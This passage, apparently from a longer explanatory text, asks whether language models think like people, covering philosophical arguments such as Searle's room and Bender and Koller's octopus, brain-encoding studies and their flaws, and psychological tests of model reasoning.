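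### Behaving like, modelling and being

Groen and Parkman's result also helps to separate three relations that people confuse when they call a machine "like" a mind. They found that the time a child takes to add two numbers is a fixed time plus 410 milliseconds for each unit in the smaller number. This formula models a child's addition, since it predicts that 4 + 3 will take 820 milliseconds longer than 4 + 1, but it doesn't add anything. A program that looked up the answer and waited for the right interval before displaying it would behave like the child without counting. A calculator is a real instance of something that adds, though it neither behaves like a child nor models one.

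Philosophers disagree about whether a computer simulation of thinking would itself think. It might be like a simulation of addition, which does add, or like a simulation of a storm, which makes nothing wet. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role among inputs, outputs and other mental states. If they are right, a machine with the right organisation would think, whatever it was made of. Their opponents believe that something about the material matters, or that causal roles leave out part of what a mental state is.

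The answer may also depend on which kind of thinking is meant. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2026 framework by the psychologist Huili Chen and colleagues. Under this framework, a machine that performs well may count as understanding something on an ability-based account, but not on a model-based account if it lacks suitable internal representations. Keller and Eisenmann also object to treating thought as all or nothing. Cognitive abilities vary among people too, so one failed test cannot show that an ability is completely absent.

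Consciousness is a separate matter from thinking. An adult who sees 5 + 7 and thinks of 12 has done some thinking without being aware of how. Someone with toothache can be vividly conscious without working anything out. Some philosophers hold that real thought requires at least the possibility of consciousness, but that is a substantive theory that needs its own defence. Without that defence, we can't treat evidence that a machine thinks as evidence that it feels anything.

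### The argument from compression

James Somers (2025), in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, an essay for *The New Yorker*, relies on this distinction. Somers is a programmer whose employer has invested in AI companies. He doesn't believe that ChatGPT has an inner life, but thinks that it "seems to know what it's talking about". His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Understanding, which is one kind of thinking, is making predictions from a compressed model of the world.
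2. Training compresses an enormous amount of text into a model of this kind.
3. A language model uses the result to produce its answers.
4. So language models think, in this sense.

The first premise, from *What Is Thought?* (2003) by the machine-learning researcher Eric Baum, is that the brain summarises experience in a way that lets it predict what comes next. If you plot people's shoe sizes against their heights, a line of best fit does something similar, summarising all the points and predicting where new ones will fall. A baby guesses where its food will land, and when the guess is wrong, the connections between its neurons change.

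But the line of best fit also compresses data and makes predictions, and nobody thinks it understands feet. The premise needs a richer model that can be used for many purposes. Somers partly supplies this with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's idea that the essence of thinking is recognising what sort of situation one is in. For example, a chess master sees a weak bishop, and an experienced swimmer sees a dangerous eddy. This is a more plausible account of understanding, but it makes the conclusion a matter of degree, and nobody has said how rich the model must be.

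The second premise is literally true in one respect. In information theory, a code can represent an event of probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits. A token the model gave a probability of 0.1 takes about 3.3 bits, while one it gave a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit. The training penalty described in the first section is the same quantity in different units, so lowering the penalty also shortens the code for the text.

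Somers also points out that the DeepSeek model is one six-hundredth the size of its training data. This is weaker evidence, because a bad copy can be small too. The writer Ted Chiang made that point in 2023 when he called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. But Chiang also said that the best way to compress a file full of sums is to write a calculator program. A table of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, while the rule takes a few lines. GPT-J's dials suggest that training can produce something much closer to the rule than to the table, although the model's errors show that it didn't fully learn the rule.

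A model of text still differs from a model of the world, because some patterns in text come from how things are and others from what people like to write about. Somers quotes the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, who thinks language models work because "they're piggybacking on language", which people have already filled with meaning. Good text prediction is therefore some evidence of a world model, and the evidence is stronger when a sentence has no familiar continuation.

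In *When it Comes to AI*, Cal Newport largely agrees with Somers and notes that Jeff Hawkins made a similar case about thinking in *On Intelligence* (2004). Newport is responding to the biologist Bret Weinstein, who had compared a language model to a baby that runs little experiments and may one day become conscious. Newport argues that a trained network is fixed, "doesn't plot or plan or learn", and has no model of its world that it can update.

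This reply identifies a real difference from Baum's picture, in which the baby continues to compress its experience. A deployed language model only uses the product of earlier compression, though even with fixed weights it can use what it was told earlier in the same conversation. Newport also goes too far in denying that these models plan, since Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyme before it writes the line leading up to it. He then infers that such a system "certainly cannot be considered conscious", but this doesn't follow, because a person whose amnesia prevents any new lasting memories is still conscious.

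Even if all the premises are true, they don't show that language models think *as people do*, because there is more than one way to compress the same data. Carrying digits and turning dials both replace the table of 10,000 sums, but they have little else in common. Hofstadter, a former sceptic, told Somers that one could say the models are thinking, "just in a somewhat alien way". The compression argument can support that conclusion, but it can't show that the models' thinking resembles human thinking more closely than that.

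Somers does offer a separate reason to expect likeness. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Pentti Kanerva proposed that the brain stores memories as points in a space with very many dimensions, so that recalling one memory brings up those near it. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that the mathematics of the transformer closely approximates Kanerva's model. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns method, but it can be no stronger than Kanerva's theory of human memory, and Somers admits that he may be "too easily moved" by the match.

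### Is running the right program enough?

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with an English rulebook for replying to messages in Chinese. He can't read Chinese, so he identifies the characters by their shapes. With a good enough rulebook, people outside would think a fluent speaker had written his replies. Searle would be doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he would understand none of the messages. He concluded that running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding.

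For a language model, the rulebook would be the weights and the instructions for multiplying them. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, so at one operation a second Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce each token. His intuition about the room is less trustworthy because this process is so unlike a man working from a booklet, but that doesn't refute him.

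The best answer to Searle is the systems reply. He plays the part of the processor, and nobody expects a processor or a single neuron to understand Chinese. If anything in the story does, it is the whole system. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But it isn't clear that he would know what the memorised process understands, any more than an adult knows how 12 came to mind. The systems reply leaves open whether the room understands anything, which is enough to block Searle's conclusion.

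Searle also applied his argument to a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the argument works, it works against any program, even one that uses exactly the same method as a person. It therefore can't show that language models are further from human thought than other programs are, and researchers can't answer it by finding humanlike methods inside those models.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that works from a giant table of stored replies, the precursor to Maudlin's machine in the previous section. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, not that computers can't be intelligent.

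A defender of language models can accept all of this and point to how the models produce their answers. The last-digit path in Claude does contain something like a small memorised table, which links 6 and 9 to 5. But if the recall theory is right, adults use a table too. Unlike Block's machine, Claude and the adult combine what they have stored to reach answers they haven't stored. Block's objection would apply to a language model that had merely memorised its conversations, but that is an objection to particular answers, which researchers can investigate case by case.

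### Words without a world

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It manages the small talk, but then the other speaker says a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give her useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning.

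They also gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they predicted that such problems would be beyond any pure language model. That prediction was wrong. GPT-J, which learned from text alone, correctly answers about 80 per cent of sums with numbers up to 99. Text contains the structure of arithmetic, and a good enough predictor can extract a lot of it.

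Arithmetic is a favourable case, though. Most of what there is to know about 7 is how it relates to other numbers, whereas a coconut is also a physical object. One reply is that people often refer to things they have never encountered. Most of us can refer to Aristotle only because we belong to a community whose use of his name goes back to him, and perhaps a language model can borrow reference in the same way. Bender and Koller could answer that people borrow reference for a few words and rely on others they learned through direct contact with things, whereas a text-only model would have to borrow it for every word. The dispute is unresolved and depends partly on whether thought needs a body.

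The argument also applies less directly to newer systems. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system "trained only on the task of string prediction". Developers now also train many models on images and reward them for completing tasks, so these models have more to learn from than the octopus had. The octopus argument doesn't establish whether that is enough for meaning.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), objected to neural networks themselves. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by proposing that thoughts have parts, like sentences, and that the mind has rules for recombining them. A neural network might handle the first thought and fail at the second, since nothing in its design guarantees that it will have both abilities or neither. They argued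 that a network that did guarantee this would just be a way of implementing symbols and rules.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni replied with an experiment, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They taught people made-up words, some of which stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating a circle three times. People interpreted new combinations correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature languages. The words' meanings kept changing, so memorising them didn't help. The network did about as well as the people and made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

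The experiment shows that a transformer can combine words as systematically as people do. It doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot does so, because this network had special training and still failed on kinds of generalisation that its training hadn't covered. Fodor and Pylyshyn could also say that the result comes from the training, not the network's design. Their other objection, that a successful network would only be implementing symbols and rules, would support the resemblance claim if it were true, because the network and the mind would then, in Marr's terms, share a method and differ in their physical mechanism.

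### From language to minds, and back again

Until recently, fluent and relevant conversation was excellent evidence of a human mind, because nothing else produced it. People still make this inference automatically. Some users of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy.

Fluent conversation is weaker evidence of humanlike thinking in a chatbot than in a stranger. Developers have trained language models on human writing until their output resembles it, so you should expect fluency whether or not the method is humanlike. To use invented numbers, suppose you are 10 per cent confident that something thinks by humanlike methods, and then discover that it converses fluently. If fluency is a hundred times likelier for a humanlike thinker than for anything else, your confidence should rise to about 92 per cent. If fluency is only one and a half times likelier,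 because the thing was trained on human writing, your confidence should rise to about 14 per cent.

People can also make the reverse inference, that if machines can talk like people, perhaps people think like the machines. In *LLMorphism*, Valerio Capraro (2026) uses the title term for "the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model". Capraro, who criticized the *Nature* comment in the previous section, suggests that the idea spreads partly by analogy and partly because terms such as "training data" and "hallucination" are now convenient ways to describe ourselves. A reader of Newport's blog makes this inference when he asks people to notice how the next word pops up as they read "the hills are alive with sounds of", and takes this to show that our thinking isn't very different from ChatGPT's.

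*They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, a review of books on AI, traces language models back to a 1950 experiment by the mathematician Claude Shannon, who measured people's unconscious knowledge of English by having them guess a text letter by letter. Capraro accepts that people predict, compress and recombine what they have learned, but it is a mistake to treat this as a general account of human thought. People and language models should be expected to agree when finishing a song lyric, and that agreement is little evidence of how someone decides whether to apologise.

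Capraro concedes that there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. One of his worries is that doctors might give too much weight to what patients say and too little to how they look, which is plausible but untested. Calling the belief a bias is also risky, because it might be partly true. Uri Hasson, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told Somers he worries "that we are similar to these models". He thinks neural networks could be the right model of cognition, and one has to judge that view on the evidence from brains and networks. Capraro's criticism applies only to people who infer that view from the way chatbots talk.

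### What would count as evidence

| Level | Evidence of likeness | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Success on unfamiliar problems across the range that people can handle | High scores on problems that may be in the training text |
| Method | The same intermediate steps, and similar patterns of difficulty and error | The system's own explanation of its answer |
| Physical mechanism | Shared physical features that, on some defended theory, thought requires | The use of the word "neuron" for both |

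A language model that answers a sum correctly may be doing arithmetic or predicting what people would write, so the answer alone doesn't show which task it is performing. A sum that people usually get wrong could distinguish the two. A model that only predicts text should repeat the common mistake, while one that is doing arithmetic should give the right answer.

Response time, psychologists' favourite measure, is not much help in comparing a transformer's method with a person's. A transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it needn't take longer over 9 + 8 than over 9 + 1. Researchers have to compare errors or the length of its written reasoning instead. They can also intervene inside the network, as they did with GPT-J's dials, which is harder to do with a person. But Anthropic warns that its method for studying models captures only a fraction of the computation,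 and that a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work to analyse, so the best evidence about method concerns short, simple tasks.

When researchers compare recordings of brain activity with activity in a language model, they are usually asking whether the two represent the same information. This is a question about method, even though the recordings are physical measurements. Even if the match were close, the brain and the model could have completely different physical mechanisms and could use the information differently.

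## Comparing transformers with the brain

Neuroscientists can use the activity inside a language model to predict activity in the brain of someone who hears or reads the same words. People often cite this as evidence that transformers and brains process language in similar ways. The strength of that evidence depends on how the prediction works and what else could explain its success.

### How an encoding model works

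An encoding model is a statistical fit that predicts brain recordings from a network's internal activity. A typical example comes from Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*

First, the person and the network receive the same words. Five volunteers listened to about five hours of podcast stories in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood flow. It took a reading every two seconds in roughly 90,000 small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers ran transcripts of the stories through several networks, including GPT-2 Small, in which each layer represents a token as 768 numbers.

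Next comes a regression for each voxel. It looks for the weights *w* that make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\sum_t (y_t - x_t\cdot w)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here *y* is the recording at time *t*, *x* is the network's activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so *x* includes the network's activity from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier. For GPT-2 Small, this means fitting 3,072 weights to 9,189 readings, and without the penalty the regression would fit a lot of noise. The fitting changes only the regression weights, not the network's.

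The researchers then test the fit on a story they kept out of the regression. They predict the voxel's activity from the network's activity and correlate the prediction with the real recording.

Even a perfect model of how the brain responds to words would not reach a correlation of 1, because a person's brain responds a little differently each time they hear the same story. Antonello and Huth played the test story five times to measure this. Researchers use such repetitions, or comparisons between people, to estimate a noise ceiling, the best correlation any model could achieve. They often divide a model's score by this ceiling.

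Suppose a model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.4. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so the model explains 9 per cent of the total variance, and no model could explain more than 16 per cent. The model therefore explains 0.09/0.16, or about 56 per cent, of the explainable variance. Dividing the correlations without squaring them gives 75 per cent. The figures of 9, 56 and 75 per cent all describe the same result, and a reader who sees only the largest will get a very flattering picture of the model.

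### The studies that made the case

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) calls a 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues the most cited of its kind. The study compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. In one set, ten people read short passages in a scanner. In another, five people read 52 sentences while electrodes recorded directly from their brains. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner. The models ranged from static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, to transformers.

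The transformer GPT2-XL predicted the brain recordings best, and in one set it accounted for 100 per cent of the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting the recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues took these findings as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. They also found that untrained transformers, with random weights, predicted the recordings surprisingly well, and suggested that the transformer's design might itself make its computations more like the brain's.

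In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for prediction more directly. They asked 50 people to work through the transcript of a 30-minute podcast and guess each of its 5,113 words from the ten before it. On average, 28 per cent of the guesses were right, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the". How predictable a word was for people correlated at 0.79 with how predictable it was for GPT-2, and people's most common guess matched GPT-2's top guess for about half the words.

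Nine patients with epilepsy then listened to the podcast, without being told to predict anything, while 1,339 electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers could use a word's static embedding to predict activity in language-related electrodes better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the patient heard the word. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and models share three principles. Both predict the next word, produce a surprise signal when the prediction is wrong, and represent words in a way that depends on context. They did not claim that the internal mechanisms are the same.

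The second principle is not specific to transformers. The review *Linguistics and human brain* describes earlier work with n-gram models, which estimate the next word from the frequencies of short word sequences. Their measure of surprise also predicts brain responses, including a well-known one about 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word. Since n-gram models have no attention heads, the match is evidence that brains are sensitive to unlikely words, but very little evidence that they use anything like attention heads.

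### A model that never saw the words

The most damaging criticism of the 2021 results concerns how Schrimpf and colleagues divided the recordings into training and test data. They used shuffled splits, which assign individual sentences to either set at random. Three sentences from a passage might be in the training data and the fourth in the test data. Brain recordings drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the fourth recording will look like the other three whatever the sentence means. A model can then predict it just by representing neighbouring sentences similarly.

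In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a baseline that does only this. It gives each passage its own code, with similar codes for nearby sentences within the passage, and contains no information about any word. In the recordings from people reading passages, it predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. When the researchers held out whole passages instead (a contiguous split), the baseline necessarily scored zero because the code for a new passage has nothing in common with the codes for old ones.

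Shuffling inflated the scores and also changed which layers looked most like the brain. In the passage recordings, these were GPT2-XL's early and late layers under shuffled splits, but its middle layers under contiguous splits. The two rankings of layers had a correlation of −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers extracted the network's activity, so anyone who used the shuffled data to find the most brainlike layer would tend to pick one of the least brainlike.

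Feghhi and colleagues also found a mundane explanation for the success of untrained transformers. In the first layer of an untrained network, each token's vector has a small positive average. The researchers add up the vectors in each sentence, so longer sentences have larger totals. The network also adds the same extra vector to tokens at the same position, so the total indicates roughly where in the passage the sentence came. Sentence length and position alone predicted brain activity better than any combination that included the untrained network.

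Hadidi and colleagues measured how much of the variance explained by a trained network could also be explained by a simpler model. For example, if GPT2-XL explains 10 per cent of the variance, a simple baseline explains 9 per cent, and the two together explain 10.5 per cent, then the network adds 1.5 points to the baseline. The baseline therefore accounts for the other 8.5 points, or 85 per cent of what the network explained by itself. Their second baseline consisted of position and word rate, the number of words in the text matched to each recording. For the passages, they added GloVe, a set of static word embeddings.

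| Recordings | Share of GPT2-XL's success that the wordless baseline accounts for (shuffled) | Share that position and word rate account for (contiguous) | Where GPT2-XL still added something (contiguous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, fMRI | Over 80% | Over 85%, with GloVe | About 3.4% of voxels |
| Sentences, electrodes | Over 50% | Over 80% | About 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories, fMRI | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | None of 60 brain regions |

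With contiguous splits, GPT2-style transformers no longer predicted brain activity consistently better than other networks that use context. Hadidi and colleagues also found that, once they left out static embeddings, models that were better at predicting the next word were not reliably better at predicting brain activity. The earlier link between the two had come from the gap between static and contextual models.

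### How far the criticism reaches

Samuel Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, assessed an earlier version of the paper. He was one of Goldstein's co-authors and so had some stake, but he called the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct". He worried that readers would extend it to the whole field. The three datasets are small and rather unusual, with isolated sentences and short passages where other groups use long natural stories. Two studies with much more data, one of which scanned about a hundred people, have found that models that are better at predicting the next word also predict brain activity better. Hadidi and colleagues accept this and restrict their conclusions to the three datasets. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had shuffled its splits.

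Some of the activity that word position predicts may also come from comprehension. In the sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the person builds up the meaning of the sentence. A baseline that tracks position will predict this rise and get the credit for it, even if comprehension causes it. Hadidi and colleagues say they can't tell whether such signals reflect the position itself, the content that goes with it, or both. The large percentages in the table therefore show that these recordings can't establish that the brain shares anything sophisticated with GPT2-XL, though it still may.

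### Why good prediction need not mean a shared method

Antonello and Huth's objection would apply even if every dataset were large and every split contiguous. They took 97 representations of the podcast stories from language models, translation systems and other language software. Like Schrimpf and colleagues, they found that representations that were better for predicting the next word were also better for predicting brain activity, with a correlation of 0.85. They also measured how well each representation could predict the internal activity of a system that translates English into German, and this ability correlated with brain prediction at 0.78. The reasoning used in 2021 would therefore imply that the brain processes English in order to translate it into German, although none of the volunteers spoke fluent German.

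A better explanation is that all these abilities draw on the same information. Representing parts of speech, topics and who is doing what to whom helps with predicting the next word, translating a sentence and anticipating a brain response. Antonello and Huth scored each representation on how well it predicted all the others. This measure of general usefulness had a correlation of 0.86 with brain prediction, about as strong as the correlation for next-word prediction. If the brain represents some feature, a model that also represents it should fit brain responses better, other things being equal, but it doesn't follow that the brain has every feature of the models that fit best.

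They also compared layers within GPT-2. The layers 60 to 80 per cent of the way through the network fit the recordings best, although the last layers are best at predicting the next word. If the brain were predicting words in the same way, the last layers should explain something about the recordings that earlier layers don't. But in GPT-2 Small, the twelfth and last layer explained nothing that the ninth did not.

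Defenders of predictive theories of the brain can reply that fMRI is too slow and coarse to show word-by-word predictions, or that the brain predicts ideas rather than words. Antonello and Huth grant both possibilities and say that their results are not evidence against prediction in the brain. They ask defenders of the second view to specify what result would count against it. Their request is fair, because the claim that the brain predicts something at some level would be compatible with nearly any recording.

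Goldstein's electrode results are better evidence because the activity came before the word. But a listener who has just heard that a photographer threw down some cookies "to try to entice the" already has monkeys in mind from the story so far. Brain activity reflecting that thought would help a researcher guess the next word even if the listener's brain was only keeping track of the plot.

Work on vision suggests that the problem is general. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. It then used each model to generate artificial judgments and checked whether that model fitted them best. Even with millions of judgments, the model that had generated them came out as the best fit less than 80 per cent of the time. That model was always among the 20 candidates, which nobody can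 assume when the data come from a brain.

### What survives the corrections

Some of the resemblance is real. With contiguous splits, GPT2-XL still predicted all three sets of recordings better than the wordless baseline, and models that use context did better than static embeddings. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations between models and fMRI recordings remain under new similarity measures and after dimensionality reduction, which guards against chance matches among thousands of variables. The correlations were also specific to models trained on human language, so a large network is not enough to produce them.

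The differences are also systematic. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examined the brain responses to stories that language models predicted poorly and found two main themes: social and emotional understanding, and common sense about physical things. Training GPT-2 XL further on material about these themes improved its match with the brain.

Being good at language does not guarantee that a model will match brain activity well. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to model language. This suggests that a network can model language without a brainlike representation.

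So brains and language models carry some of the same information about a text, though they may still use it in different ways.

### Creative thinking and button presses

In most of these experiments, people only listen or read. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings from 170 people who had to think of original uses for everyday objects such as a kite. Each person saw only about 23 objects. That is too few to fit a regression, but 23 objects form 253 pairs, so the researchers compared patterns of similarity instead. For every pair of objects, they measured how different the two brain responses were and how different the model's two internal states were, then checked whether the two measures ranked the pairs in a similar order.

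Larger models matched activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions involved in creative thinking, more closely than smaller ones (r = 0.55). Models that produced more original ideas also matched it more closely (r = 0.52). Neither relationship appeared when people merely listed an object's typical properties, or in a brain network involved in movement.

The design is more careful than many, but the result is narrower than the title suggests. The two correlations come from different ways of extracting the model's activity, and each is weaker under the other method. Both also weaken once the model starts writing its answer, when one would expect it to be doing the creative work. In most comparisons, the overall match was about as close for listing properties as for creative thinking. The advantage of larger and more inventive models is specific to creativity here, but the resemblance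 itself is not.

Ngo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Path to Intelligence*, used a task that involved no language. Patients with electrodes in their brains watched a target and pressed a button when it changed colour, after either half a second or a second and a half. The researchers rewrote each trial as text, with one entry for every 10 milliseconds: "start", "cue", "button", or "na" when nothing happened. After reading six examples, a language model predicted the time of the button press to within about 64 milliseconds on average. The researchers then trained a mapping from the model's internal states to the patients' brain activity, and reported that the mapping captured the timing of the real signal.

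This is weak evidence that the model and the brain are alike. The abstract describes the mapping as linear, but part of it is a neural network with four hidden layers, which can create structure of its own. Ngo and colleagues also compared the moments at which the brain and the model best distinguished short delays from long ones. In two one-second windows, these moments fell within 250 milliseconds of each other in 50 and 42 per cent of cases. Two random points in a window that long would be that close about 44 per cent of the time. In an earlier half-second window, the moments matched more often than chance, but on short trials the cue to press the button came at the end of that window. Both the brain and the model received information about the cue, which could explain the match.

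Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped a language model's internal features into 270 "parcels" according to the tasks that activate them, much as neuroscientists divide up the cortex. The parcels predicted people's brain responses to natural language better than conventional measures of the model's activity did, especially in association cortex, which combines information from the senses and memory. Sun and colleagues state that this does not imply biological equivalence. The risk is that a method borrowed from brain science will make the model look like a brain. A useful check would be the one in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, a study of visual cortex, which tests whether a model reproduces each brain region's characteristic pattern of similarity to the other regions. These patterns are very stable from person to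 person, but even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce them.

### Could neurons run a transformer?

Other researchers compare designs instead of recordings. At first sight, attention looks biologically hopeless, because a transformer keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token and compares the current query with all of them. But without the softmax step, the same calculation has another form:

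$$\sum_i (q\cdot k_i)\,v_i=\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{T}\Big)\,q$$

Without the softmax, a transformer's attention can be computed in two equivalent ways. The first searches through a list of everything the system has read. The second uses one grid of connection strengths, and each new token strengthens a connection in proportion to the product of the activity at its two ends. This is Hebb's rule, an old idea in neuroscience often summarised as "neurons that fire together wire together". Synapses could plausibly do this, and it requires no list. With the softmax, the two methods are no longer exactly equal, so a biological version has to approximate the softmax or do without it.

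*Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (Leo Kozachkov, Ksenia Kastanenka and Dmitry Krotov, 2023) proposes a way for brain cells to approximate a transformer's attention. Astrocytes are star-shaped brain cells that biologists long regarded as little more than support for neurons, and a single one can touch a million synapses. In this proposal, the synapses store the keys and values. The astrocyte adds up activity across many synapses and scales the result, which performs the division that makes attention weights add up to one.

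James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens (2022) related transformers to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. They modified a transformer so that it updated its representation of position with every movement, and trained it to predict what it would encounter next in a space. It developed units that resemble place cells, which fire at one location, and grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. They also showed that the modified transformer is mathematically close to an existing model of the hippocampus.

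The most recent proposal, *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025), describes a new language model architecture made of artificial neurons that interact only with their neighbours in a network. Its working memory consists entirely of Hebbian changes to the connections. The researchers, who work for Pathway, the company that developed the model, report that it rivals GPT-2-type transformers of equal size, from 10 million to a billion weights, and that particular connections strengthen when the text mentions a particular concept. The subtitle calls the architecture "the missing link between the transformer and models of the brain", though the abstract describes only "one possible mechanism" by which human neurons could produce speech.

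None of this shows that the brain runs a transformer. An adult could add 36 and 59 using angles on a dial, as GPT-J does, but that is no reason to think that adults do. Networks of simple neurons can carry out a vast range of computations, so a proof that they could carry out attention mainly answers the objection that attention is biologically impossible. To show that the brain does carry it out, researchers need a prediction that would fail if the brain worked in another way. Kozachkov's hypothesis can supply one, since interfering with astrocytes should impair the use of context in specific ways. Whittington's work has the strongest support, because place and grid cells exist in the brain and nobody built them into the network by hand. Even so, neuroscientists know these cells mainly from studies of animals navigating, and the transformer that reproduced them had modifications that ordinary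 language models lack. The Dragon Hatchling has a similar limitation, since it is a newly designed network, and its resemblance to the brain would not make ChatGPT any more like a brain.

### Is language separate from thought?

Neuroscience also provides a popular argument against language models. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, 2024) reviewed evidence that the brain areas for language are distinct from those for reasoning. The areas that respond when people read or listen are largely inactive during arithmetic and logic puzzles. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke, can still do sums, play chess and work out what someone else believes. Other people speak fluently despite serious intellectual disabilities.

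Benjamin Riley (2025) turned this into a case against the AI industry in *Large language mistake*, an essay for The Verge. His reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Human thought is largely independent of language.
2. Large language models are models of language.
3. So they can imitate the communicative function of language, but not thinking or reasoning.
4. So making them bigger will not produce general intelligence.

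The evidence for the first premise is good, although psychologists still argue about how much language helps with certain kinds of thinking. But the step to the third requires a further premise, that a system which learns from language can acquire only what the brain's language areas do. Nothing in the brain scans supports that. People used more than their language areas to write the training text, which contains proofs, chess games, recipes and quarrels. Being able to follow a proof helps a system predict its next line. GPT-J is already a counterexample, because it learned from text alone to do sums that a person would do outside the language areas.

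The second premise is also less secure than the name "language model" makes it sound, because many of these models now learn from more than text.

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues used the same neuroscience more cautiously. They distinguish formal competence, the ability to produce grammatical language, from functional competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of situations. Models had become very good at the first but remained patchy at the second. They recommended looking for systems with separate mechanisms for the two, which engineers might build in or which might develop during training, rather than giving up on these models. Their distinction explains why good grammar is poor evidence of good reasoning, but it doesn't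 set a limit on what training can achieve.

A weaker version of Riley's argument is harder to dismiss. Text may record some kinds of thought poorly, such as working out how to calm a frightened child or whether a shelf will hold. The brain responses that GPT-2 XL failed to predict concerned these same kinds of thought, social understanding and physical common sense. But its predictions improved after more training, so at least part of the gap came from what the model had not yet learned.

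If people can reason without words, as the evidence from aphasia suggests, a system that has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem relies on words in a way that people need not. How much this difference matters depends on what the network works out before it writes anything down, and on whether the written reasoning accurately describes that process.

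## How the models reason in psychological tests and inside the network

Psychologists learned a great deal about human reasoning before they could scan a brain, mostly by studying mistakes. An unusual mistake is better evidence of how someone reasons than a correct answer, because fewer methods would produce it. If a language model makes the same mistakes as people on the same problems, that is some evidence that it uses similar methods.

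### Logic and belief

People are more likely to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, many people agree that if all students read, and some people who read also write essays, then some students must write essays. They are much less likely to agree that if all students read, and some people who read are professors, then some students must be professors. The two arguments have the same form, and both are invalid because the readers who write essays might not include any students.

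In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. They wrote new problems, so that the models were less likely to have memorised the answers, and gave them to people and to models from 2022 and 2023, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both people and models judged arguments more accurately when logic and belief agreed, and both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. The models were also less confident on problems people took longer to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the type of problem and whether the model got it right.

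The likeness was weaker in a harder puzzle, the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break it. Most people choose D, but they pick 3 much more often than 7. They do better if the cards show people's drinks and ages, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

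Models also did better with realistic rules, but their mistakes differed from people's. They were less likely to choose the two cards that match the rule, and more likely to choose an irrelevant card such as F. This difference depends partly on how the researchers turn a model's probabilities into an answer, so it is less certain than the improvement with realistic rules.

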